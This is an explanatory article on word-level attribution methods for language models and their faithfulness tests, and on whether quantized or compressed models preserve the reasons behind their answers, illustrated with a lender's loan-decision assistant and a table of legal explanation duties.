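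The table shows which duties require a faithful explanation and which require only one that the recipient can understand. None of the duties requires an account of the model's internal features or circuits, although an expert examining a disputed explanation might use one.

| Duty and status in December 2026 | Who explains to whom | Subject | Kind of explanation that fits | Faithful or only intelligible? |
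|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h); in force | Controller to the person affected | One decision and the procedure behind it | Counterfactual example, or an attribution put into plain words | Both: the procedure "actually applied", in plain language |
| AI Act Article 13; from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider to deployer | Whole system | Documentation, with tools for interpreting outputs where available | Mainly intelligible to the deployer |
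| AI Act Article 86; formally applicable since August 2026, practical effect disputed | Deployer to the person affected | One decision | Plain-language account of the system's role and the main elements | Intelligible; faithful too on BEUC's reading |
| Regulation B; in force, CFPB circulars withdrawn | Creditor to applicant | One refusal or other adverse action | Short list of principal reasons, which an attribution or counterfactual test can support | Faithful and specific; no need to explain why a factor counted |
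| FDA condition for unregulated decision support; in force | Developer to health professional | One recommendation and the system | Documentation, with the evidence and patient data behind the recommendation | Intelligible and open to checking; not necessarily faithful |
| US model-risk guidance; replaced in April 2026, excludes generative AI | Bank to supervisor | Whole system | Documentation and test results | Documentation must describe the model in use; no duty to explain single outputs |
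| Colorado AI Act as enacted in 2024; since postponed and reopened | Deployer to consumer | One adverse decision | Principal reasons and the system's contribution | Both |

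## How are word-level attributions computed, and how are they tested?

An attribution always explains one number that the model computed. For the lender's assistant, that number is usually the probability of "decline" or the score z from which it is computed. Gradient methods and relevance propagation work backwards through the network, so they need its weights. LIME and SHAP only alter the text and record how the output changes, so they also work on a model that the lender rents from someone else.

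Nobody knows beforehand which words a model used, so attributions cannot be checked against known correct answers. The usual test is to delete the top-ranked words and see whether the model's confidence falls. This test has problems, and several standard methods have done poorly on recent tests of this kind.

### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input number changes very slightly. Deep learning software computes gradients during training, in a backward pass that runs from the output to the first layer, and an explanation can use the same pass. Before the first layer, the model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Gradient times input multiplies each of these numbers by its gradient and adds up the products:

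score(i) = Σ x(i, d) · ∂F/∂x(i, d)

F is the output to explain, x(i, d) is the d-th number in the embedding of token i, and the sum runs over d. One forward and one backward pass give the scores for the whole letter. If the model were linear, the scores would be exact contributions.

However, gradients measure only how the output responds to small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows why this is a problem with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for the output, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. The same could happen with a letter that mentions ten missed payments. If the assistant already gives its answer a probability close to 1, a small change to any one word's embedding barely affects that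 probability, so every word's score is close to zero.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(i) dα

Here i numbers the input values, and a token's score is the sum of the scores for the values in its embedding. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient, 0.5, times the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of this difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

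Choosing a baseline is awkward for text. The usual one sets every embedding to zero, which doesn't correspond to any word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, note that points along the path have the same problem, since there may be no word halfway between "good" and a blank, and the model never trained on such inputs. Their method replaces the straight line with a path that stays close to real words, and it did better than integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. All the models were small ones from the BERT family, an older kind of transformer.

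Several proofs identify integrated gradients as the only method with certain desirable properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the result depends on those assumptions.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one around a single input. For the letter, the procedure would be:

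1. Make many copies of the letter, each with a random selection of words deleted. Describe each copy by a list z, with 1 for every word kept and 0 for every word deleted.
2. Run the assistant on each copy and record f(z), the probability of "decline".
3. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the full letter and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Find the linear model g(z) = w(0) + Σ w(i) · z(i) that minimises Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², using no more than a chosen number of words.

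The weight w(i) is the attribution for word i. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed, as accuracy alone would not have, that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, nearly always under "Atheism".

Each copy requires one model run. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction from a random forest, a classifier that needs fairly little computation, took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes.

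A linear model cannot represent how words change each other's effect. If a letter contains "never missed a payment", "missed" counts against the applicant in copies without "never" but hardly at all in copies with it, so no single weight for "missed" is right for both. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist then. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing the result to the user.

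### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word joins a set of other words:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that lacks word i, n is the number of words, and f(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. A simpler example uses whole sentences instead of words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of "decline" is 0.20 for an empty letter, 0.05 with only the sentence about employment, 0.60 with only the sentence about missed payments, and 0.48 with both. Adding the missed payments sentence raises the probability by 0.40 if the letter is empty and by 0.43 if the employment sentence is already there, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.415. Adding the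 employment sentence lowers the probability by 0.15 or 0.12, so its Shapley value is −0.135. The two values add up to 0.28, the difference between the full letter and the empty one.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the output, absent words score zero, and a word's score never falls when the model changes so that the word contributes more.

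Exact values require a run for every subset of words. The example letter has 17 words and therefore 131,072 subsets, while a letter of 40 words has over a trillion. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates the values with LIME's regression but a different weight for each copy:

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where k is the number of words kept and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. For the 17-word letter, a copy with one word kept or one word deleted has a weight of 0.059, and a copy with eight words kept about 0.000009. If the regression used every subset, it would return the exact Shapley values. In practice it uses a sample. Even so, SHAP remains slow on language models. According to *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), an earlier SHAP-based study of self-explanations could handle only about 100 examples, whereas a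 variant based on LIME scaled to tens of thousands.

### Relevance propagation and AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. The total stays the same at every layer. The basic rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to it:

R(i) = Σ [ c(i, j) / (z(j) + ε) ] · R(j)

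The sum runs over the units j that input i feeds. The term c(i, j) is the amount input i adds to unit j, z(j) is the total added to unit j by all its inputs, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs add 3 and −1 to a unit, its total is 2. If that unit has a relevance of 4, the first input receives 6 and the second receives −2.

Transformers contain operations that this rule does not cover. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recounts that early versions applied LRP rules only inside attention and left out the feed-forward blocks, which hold nearly all the weights in a model like gpt-oss-120b. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out rules for the difficult operations. Where the network multiplies two computed quantities, such as an attention weight and the information it carries, each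 receives half the relevance. Normalisation steps pass relevance on unchanged. For the softmax, the function that turns scores x into attention weights s, the rule is

R_in(i) = x(i) · ( R(i) − s(i) · Σ R(j) )

AttnLRP needs about two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the letter's length. Achtibat and colleagues tested it on LLaMA 2-7B by replacing tokens in order of importance, once from most to least important and once in reverse. They then measured the area between the two confidence curves. On film reviews, AttnLRP scored 2.50, integrated gradients 1.23, gradient times input 0.12, and random attributions −0.01. They did not run Kernel SHAP on the language models because it required too much computation.

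*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a theoretical flaw in LRP with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, AttnLRP's rule assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the three numbers. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. An attribution can therefore change when engineers rearrange a model's arithmetic without changing any of its answers. *Revisiting LRP* shows that earlier versions of LRP also ignore the part of the network that encodes word order, so the relevance they assign does not add up to the output.

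| Method | What it needs | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Weights, to compute gradients | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Weights, to compute gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| LIME | Outputs only | One forward pass per altered copy, often thousands |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs only | One forward pass per altered copy; exact values need 2ⁿ for n words |
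| AttnLRP | Weights, activations and a rule for every operation | About two forward passes and one backward pass |

### From one label to generated text

If the assistant writes a paragraph instead of a label, there is no single probability to explain. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(y(t) | x, y(1), …, y(t−1))

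An analyst can attribute each term separately, which gives a grid with one row per output token and one column per input token. With integrated gradients or Shapley values, adding the rows gives the attribution for the whole text. Sundararajan and colleagues made such a grid for an English-to-German translation, in which "morning" received most of the attribution for "morgen".

Each row also has columns for the tokens that the model has already written, and in reasoning models these can receive most of the credit. Suppose the assistant writes "the applicant missed payments" before it answers. The row for "decline" may then give most of the credit to that sentence and little to the letter. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links the rows into a graph and traces the credit back to the prompt. If 70 per cent of the credit for "decline" went to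 the generated sentence, and 90 per cent of the credit for that sentence went to "missed" in the letter, then "missed" would receive 63 per cent by this route. On two question sets, the graph beat separate rows in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 11 per cent, and on mathematics problems the average gain was 16 per cent. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters.

An analyst applying LIME or SHAP to a reasoning model has another choice to make. The analyst can keep the original reasoning while deleting words from the letter, but then the reasoning still mentions the missed payments even when the letter no longer does. Having the model generate new reasoning for each copy avoids this, but it takes much more compute and adds more random variation.

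### Are attention weights explanations?

Attention weights are a candidate for word-level attribution because the model already computes them and they show how much each token draws on the others. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that these weights do not explain predictions. If they did, they should correlate with gradients and with the effect of deleting words, and different weights should produce different predictions. Jain and Wallace found that they could often shuffle the weights with little effect on the output, and that they could construct weights that emphasized entirely different words but left the prediction nearly unchanged. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith reached a similar conclusion by removing tokens, according to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), though they found that the tokens with the highest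 weights generally mattered more than those with the lowest.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights of a finished model, which can bias the test because the rest of the network never adapted to them, as *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) notes. Wiegreffe and Pinter tried to train models with deliberately different weights, but found this difficult, and their success depended on the task. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) adds that the substitute weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. The learned weights also improved a simpler network when Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred them to it, so they contained real information about the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention offers one possible explanation among several.

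The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Jain and Wallace wanted the one account of what caused the output, while Wiegreffe and Pinter defended the weaker claim that attention is informative. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran experiments with people and concluded that attention failed as an explanation even on tasks where it correlated well with word importance. But their study measured trust and reliance, and people can trust an unfaithful explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

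The practical case against using raw attention to explain a large model is fairly strong. gpt-oss-120b has 2,304 attention heads, and the attention weights don't show which heads to look at. The weights also leave out the feed-forward blocks. In tests by Achtibat and colleagues on LLaMA 2-7B, attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through all the layers, did worse than random scores. A version that combined attention with gradients did much better, ranking second to AttnLRP on next-word prediction for Wikipedia text and third on film reviews. Attention is useful as part of an attribution method, but a lender should not present a heatmap of attention weights as its reasons for refusing a loan.

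### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed the two tests of faithfulness that researchers now use most widely. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when someone deletes the top-ranked words. Sufficiency is the fall when someone keeps only those words:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

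Here m is the probability of the answer the model gave for the full input x, and r is the set of top-ranked words. A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a high score means the words were not sufficient.

In an invented example, the assistant gives "decline" a probability of 0.60 for the sentence "I missed two card payments last spring" and 0.20 for an empty letter. An attribution ranks "missed" first, "payments" second and "two" third.

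| Top-ranked words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missed | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| missed, payments | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| missed, payments, two | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Average | | 0.32 | | 0.10 |

A poor attribution might rank "last" and "spring" highest. Deleting them would lower the probability only to 0.59, for a comprehensiveness of 0.01. Keeping only those two words would lower it to 0.22, for a sufficiency of 0.38.

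Both scores depend on how many words researchers delete, so they average over several cut-offs. Tropeano and colleagues used the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of tokens. Either score can be negative, which means that the model became more confident after the deletion. This is a bad sign for the attribution if the supposedly important words were deleted (comprehensiveness), but a good sign if only those words were kept (sufficiency).

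### Weaknesses and replies

#### Methods disagree

Two respectable methods can divide credit for the same output differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan et al. concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Methods can also differ widely on real text. You et al. used a BERT model and short film reviews to compare methods with leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time and records the change in the output. The correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for an older form of LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients.

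Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. If a letter mentions the missed payments twice, deleting one mention changes the output little, so both mentions score near zero. In the same experiment, AttnLRP did slightly better than leave-one-out when You and colleagues deleted words cumulatively. The methods therefore disagree partly because they measure different things, since a word can matter on its own, on average, or only together with others. That is a reason to choose the method before seeing the results.

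#### Sampling adds noise

LIME and Kernel SHAP use randomly altered copies of a text, so two runs can give different scores for the same letter. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this, because copies that differ greatly from the original get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and treats sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Using more copies and averaging several runs reduces the variation but takes more computation. Tropeano and colleagues averaged over three random seeds and, to save computation, tested only 200 examples per dataset. A comparison between an original model and a compressed one should start by comparing the original with itself under different seeds, because sampling noise could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of compression.

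#### Deletion creates unnatural inputs

Deleting words can leave text that no one would write, such as "I two card last spring". If the model's confidence then falls, the cause may be the loss of important words or just the odd text. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, and it applies both to the tests and to LIME and SHAP, which rely on the same kind of deletion.

Soft versions of the tests make the damage less abrupt by blanking each token at random, with a probability that depends on its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this introduced a new bias, because methods that give high scores to many words keep more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores got the better result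 on soft sufficiency, 0.132 against 0.089 (in this version, higher is better). Huang and Chan corrected the bias by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same share of the text. They acknowledge that blanked tokens still differ from natural text.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a more radical response, which is to train the model on text with masked words. It requires a faithful attribution to predict the effects of changing the input, using only kinds of changes the model was trained on. By this definition, gradient methods fail the first condition and deletion methods fail the second. Training on masked text would make deletion a fair test, but a lender that has downloaded a finished model would have to train it further and validate the result as a new model.

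#### Both scores shrink with confidence

Comprehensiveness cannot exceed the model's confidence before any words are deleted. Suppose a compressed assistant gives the example sentence a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.60, still gives an empty letter 0.20, and ranks the words as before. If deleting "missed" and "payments" lowers the probability to 0.225, comprehensiveness is 0.175, half the original model's 0.35. Sufficiency might also halve, from 0.08 to 0.04. The drop in comprehensiveness looks like a loss of faithfulness and the drop in sufficiency looks like a gain, although the model uses the words in the same proportions.

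Dividing each score by the effect of removing the whole text corrects for this. The original model's comprehensiveness becomes 0.35 / 0.40 and the compressed model's becomes 0.175 / 0.20, both 0.875. The soft tests include a similar correction, but it becomes unstable when blanking the whole text has little effect. On one yes/no question set, Huang and Chan obtained normalised comprehensiveness scores as high as 2.4, because partly blanked inputs changed the output more than completely blank ones.

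### How well the methods work on recent models

Huang and Chan ran their corrected tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using three classification datasets and two datasets of generated text. For sufficiency, every method beat random scores on average, but no method was clearly best. Most beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need that much context to do the task at all or whether the methods ranked the wrong words highest. The second possibility would be worse for a lender, because a lender has to name a few principal reasons.

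The comprehensiveness results were weaker. On one model, raw attention and two methods that alter the input did slightly worse than random scores. On the other, gradient times input did worse than random scores, and integrated gradients tied with them at 0.499. Huang and Chan's method, which combines gradients with attention, came first on both models but scored only 0.520 on the second.

These results probably understate how well integrated gradients performs, because Huang and Chan used only 16 points along the path, while its inventors recommend 20 to 300. The comparison also omitted LIME, Kernel SHAP and AttnLRP. AttnLRP's strong results come from its developers' own tests on older models, and You and colleagues used BERT for their independent criticism, so neither shows how well AttnLRP works on current models.

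Huang and Chan also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but Moonshot's K3 is 40 times larger. They quantized the Llama to 4 bits to fit it on one chip, so even that result is for a compressed model. A lender cannot assume that a method's ranking carries over to the model it runs, but it can repeat the comparison on its own letters and check whether each method at least beats random scores.

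## Why can a compressed model give the same answer for different reasons?

A model's answer is the sum of many contributions, and compression can change the contributions while leaving the sum almost the same. Accuracy measures how often the answer is right, so it doesn't show this change, but attributions can.

### A rounding example

Suppose a model scores letters by adding up word weights, 1.4 for "missed" and 0.6 for "overdrawn", and answers "decline" if the score is above 1.2. A letter with both words scores 2.0. Because the model is linear, "missed" accounts for exactly 70 per cent of the score and "overdrawn" for 30 per cent. Rounding the weights to whole numbers makes both 1. The letter still scores 2.0 and the answer is still "decline", but each word now accounts for 50 per cent of the score.

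The original model scores a letter containing only "missed" at 1.4 and declines, while the rounded model scores it at 1.0 and does not. The two models will still have identical accuracy if the lender's test letters always contain both words or neither. Both attributions are faithful because each correctly describes its own model, but they no longer match.

In this example, one weight loses 0.4 and the other happens to gain 0.4, so the errors cancel. GPTQ is designed to cancel rounding errors by adjusting the remaining weights. That protects accuracy, but nothing in the method preserves each word's share.

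Real quantization uses a much finer grid than whole numbers. Under the round-to-nearest rule, 4 bits would give weights of 1.4 and 0.525, a 73/27 split, and 8 bits would give a 69.9/30.1 split. But a real model has billions of rounded weights, so the effect also depends on how the errors change as they pass through the layers.

### How rounding errors spread and cancel

Each layer adds its errors to the residual stream along with its output, so the error at any depth is the sum of the errors from all the layers before it (*Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, 2026). If 64 layers each add an error of size 1, the total is typically about 8 when the errors are unrelated, because they partly cancel, and 64 when they all point in the same direction.

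Trained models do better than chance. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the weights of the 64-layer model Qwen3-32B to a 4-bit format and compared its internal states with the original's on the same text. The squared error changes at each layer by

‖E(l)‖² − ‖E(l−1)‖² = ‖e(l)‖² + 2 · E(l−1) · e(l)

where E(l−1) is the error inherited from earlier layers and e(l) is the error that layer l adds. Suppose the inherited error has size 3 and the new one size 2. If they are at right angles, the result has size 3.6. If the new error points partly against the old one, with a cosine of −0.5, the result is only 2.6.

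In the first 48 layers, this opposition cancelled about half of the squared error that the layers added. In an untrained copy with random weights, it cancelled almost nothing, and the final error was 5.5 times as large as in the trained model, although rounding distorted the weights by about the same amount. When Chen and colleagues removed the opposition from layers 17 to 48 of the trained model, the final error relative to the signal almost tripled. Nearly all of the opposition came from how layers respond to a disturbed input, so a trained network partly corrects its own errors.

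The correction is incomplete. By the end of the network, the vector that determines the next token pointed an average of 12.5 degrees away from the original's. The output changed much less, because a rotation in thousands of dimensions barely affects the vector's angle to any single token's weights (0.16 degrees on average). Accuracy on six benchmarks fell by an average of 0.43 points, although the most probable next token changed at 8 to 13 per cent of positions. Chen and colleagues did not compute attributions, but their results show that a model's internal states can change much more than its benchmark scores.

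Errors can also grow. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, describe the process with the approximation

R(l+1) ≈ G(l) · R(l) + Q(l)

Here R is the squared error relative to the signal, Q is the new error, and G is the factor by which a layer multiplies the error it receives. If G is 1.1, an error grows 17-fold over 30 layers, and if G is 0.95, it shrinks to about a fifth. In 3-bit versions of Qwen3, the middle layers of the smaller models kept amplifying errors, while those in the larger models mostly passed them on unchanged or slightly reduced them.

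### Changed answers behind unchanged averages

Accuracy can stay the same when many individual answers change, if about as many become right as become wrong. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared 50 quantized versions of ten models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) with the originals, pairing their responses to each prompt in 13 datasets on social bias. On a dataset of multi-turn conversations, 21 per cent of responses flipped between biased and unbiased without a statistically significant change in the total bias score.

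Another language model judged which free-text responses were biased, and it overcounted changes on some datasets, so the 21 per cent may be too high. The figure was still 13 to 14 per cent on two multiple-choice datasets that needed no judge. Changes in different groups of people could also offset each other. Across the quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased responses about short people fell by 10.3 per cent, while those about men rose by 7 per cent.

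Most flips affected answers the original model was unsure of. Very uncertain responses changed 10 to 20 per cent of the time, while confident ones changed less than 2 per cent on most datasets. When Hua and colleagues trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, more responses flipped. Quantization could easily reverse the decision in the example letter, where "decline" was at 0.48 and "refer" at 0.41.

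Ordinary benchmarks show the same pattern. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 public comparisons between an original and a compressed model, each on a single task. The median share of answers that changed between right and wrong was 12 per cent, more than five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, yet a median of 7.2 per cent of answers had changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme of these, on a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. For newer quantized models the median was lower, at 4.8 per cent, but still about five times the change in their accuracy.

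In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) propose reporting correctness agreement, the share of questions that both models answer correctly. If both models have accuracy a, this share can be anywhere from 2a − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to a. Two models that are each 60 per cent accurate could therefore both be right on as few as 20 per cent of the questions or as many as 60 per cent.

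Rababah and colleagues' measurements are less convincing than their definition. Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and its 6-bit version each scored 52 per cent on a test with two options per question, which is close to guessing. Both were right on only 29.4 per cent of the questions, but two models guessing independently would both be right on about 27 per cent. Rababah and colleagues also report that 31.8 per cent of decisions flipped in another comparison, but this falls to 15.4 per cent without the questions both models got wrong. In that comparison, the accuracy of Mistral-7B fell from 80.8 per cent to 71.0 per cent at 8 bits and was 71.1 per cent at 4 bits, which suggests that they scored the original model differently.

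In an earlier and broader comparison, *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models* (2024), Rai, Pal and Awekar trained BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model from 2018, and five smaller BERT models to answer questions about a text. They measured how far each smaller model's errors overlapped with BERT-large's by dividing the number of questions both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The overlap was 0.53 for BERT-base and 0.22 for Tiny-BERT, the smallest. The smaller models were also easier to fool by swapping a few words. On film reviews, such an attack cut BERT-large's accuracy from 94 to 56 per cent and Tiny-BERT's from 85 to 11.

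These results are weak evidence about quantization. Google trained BERT-base separately and released it alongside BERT-large, so it is not a compressed version, and Rai and colleagues describe the other four models as products of distillation. The overlap also has to fall when a smaller model makes more mistakes. If the larger model makes 100 errors and the smaller one repeats them all and adds 100 more, the overlap is 0.5.

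Flipped answers also don't prove that a model's reasons have changed. When two answers score almost equally, a tiny numerical change can flip the result even if each word's share of the influence stays almost the same. A model can also give the same answer for different reasons, which counting flipped answers wouldn't detect.

### Does compression harm larger models more?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, show how an answer can survive damage inside the network. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Certain attention heads, called retrieval heads, find the name and raise its score. Others, called copy-suppression heads, lower it again. The researchers damaged the retrieval heads and measured the margin, which is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Their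 accounting is exact:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the support for "Mary" that the damaged heads no longer provide, and H is how far the margin falls. The network makes up the difference because suppression weakens (R), other heads and feed-forward blocks contribute more (B), and the final normalisation step changes slightly (N).

In Pythia-410M, a small open model, rounding ten retrieval heads to 4 bits with deliberately poor settings removed 1.70 points of support, but the margin fell by only 0.54. Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters by switching off enough retrieval heads in each to remove 0.5 points of support. Pythia-410M made up for all of the loss, and its margin rose by 0.05 points. The largest model's margin fell by 0.38 points.

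The proposed explanation is that the smaller models favour "Mary" more strongly in their middle layers than at the end, and the copy-suppression heads reduce this overshoot. When the retrieval heads weaken, the overshoot shrinks, so suppression eases automatically. Suppression amounted to about 25 per cent of the margin in the smallest model but only 5 per cent in the largest, so the largest had little suppression to ease. The overshoot and the suppression broadly developed together during training, but the researchers did not intervene to test whether one causes the other.

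Other attention heads also compensated less in the larger models. In a second test with about 0.8 points of damage, they recovered roughly 80 per cent of the remaining loss in the smallest model and 9 per cent in the largest. Yet when Gupta and colleagues stopped 34 of these backup heads from adjusting in the largest model, the margin fell by a further 0.30 points, so larger models still have useful backups. The backup heads' adjustments may partly cancel one another, but nobody has tested this.

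Quantization gave a similar trend. When the researchers rounded only retrieval heads to 4 bits, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 0.55 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.91 in the largest, and from 0.41 to 0.98 in OPT, another model family. They also pruned half of the eligible heads. Compensation shrank as models grew when the pruned heads included many of the most important retrieval heads, but showed no steady trend when the heads were chosen at random.

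The paper's subtitle claim that compression hurts more as models scale is too broad. Gupta and colleagues tested one simple task on older models, left the copy-suppression heads untouched, and tried to damage every model by a similar amount. Real quantization tends to damage larger models less. Rounding 40 retrieval heads in one Pythia model and 170 in another, with sensible settings, removed less than 0.5 points. When Zhou and colleagues quantized whole Qwen3 models to 4 bits, the 0.6-billion-parameter model kept 71 per cent of its above-chance performance, while the 14-billion-parameter model kept 98 per cent. Hua and colleagues found no consistent effect of size on bias, and Wang and colleagues found that attributions written by the model itself lost more faithfulness in smaller models.

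The compensation matters more for explanations than the size trend does. When a small model still answers "Mary" because other components have taken over, an explanation based on the original model's circuit no longer applies, and an accuracy test doesn't detect the change. If the pattern is general, such hidden changes could be more common in small models, because damage to large models shows more in their output.

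### The case for expecting little change at 8 bits

There is strong evidence that 8-bit compression hardly changes a model's answers. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared three small models with their 8-bit versions on 307,900 decisions. The versions chose the same answer about 99 per cent of the time, and accuracy changed by at most 0.018 points. Merging a fine-tuned add-on into the main weights, a routine step that involves no quantization, changed 0.45 to 0.68 per cent of answers by itself. Because 8-bit rounding errors are tiny and the answers hardly change, many engineers would expect the explanations to hardly change either, and would say that the problem matters only for aggressive compression.

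*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even with an average of 5.7 bits per weight, a version of Qwen3-8B preferred the same next token as the original 98.1 per cent of the time. The remaining differences were stylistic, such as synonyms and punctuation. In the study by Hua and colleagues, 8-bit quantization significantly changed about 2 per cent of total bias scores, compared with 9 to 13 per cent for the 4-bit methods.

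A compressed model that preserves the original's answers may not preserve its explanations. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) tested this on five image classifiers. After quantization to 8 bits, DenseNet161's LIME attributions had a correlation of 0.987 with the original's, but EfficientNet-B0's had a correlation of only 0.228. Yet in tests that removed and restored the highlighted parts of the images, EfficientNet-B0's attributions scored about as well on faithfulness after quantization as before.

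LIME's random sampling may account for part of this, since a gradient-based method gave a higher correlation of 0.670 for the same network. These networks are also not transformers. Still, the results show that 8-bit precision does not guarantee similar explanations in every kind of network. The engineers' expectation is a reasonable starting point for language models, but it needs to be tested on them directly.

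### What would have to be measured

Researchers could test for this directly, using inputs on which both models give the same answer with similar confidence. They could make identical edits to each input, such as deleting one word at a time, and compare how much each model's output changes. In the rounding example, deleting "missed" lowers the original model's score by 1.4 and the rounded model's by 1.0, so the difference is visible without any attribution method. Perplexity is not a substitute for this test because it can miss damage to internal features.

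Researchers could then compare the 8-bit model's attributions with the original's. If they match to within sampling noise, the engineers are right. If agreement is clearly lower, a separate faithfulness test on each model can help explain why. If the attributions are faithful to both models but disagree, that suggests a real change in how the models use the input. If they are unfaithful, the disagreement may only show that the attribution method works badly. Repeating the comparison at 8 and 4 bits on several sizes of one model family, with every layer quantized, would also show whether compression changes the reasons behind larger models' answers more or less than those behind smaller models' answers.

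## Do word-level attributions stay faithful after compression?

Removing a quarter of a language model's attention layers usually reduces its accuracy only slightly, but it can make LIME and SHAP attributions much less faithful, or sometimes more faithful, and measuring accuracy doesn't reveal either change. This evidence comes mainly from Tropeano and colleagues. Direct evidence on quantization and distillation is limited to one small French study of quantized text classifiers and some experiments on image networks, whose results may not apply to text.

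### Removing attention layers one at a time

Tropeano and colleagues used five models with 32 or 36 layers each: Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Qwen-3 4B and Qwen-3 8B. They ranked each model's attention layers by importance using eight passages of general web text, not examples from the tasks. They then removed up to 16 attention layers from each model, starting with the least important, and kept all the feed-forward blocks.

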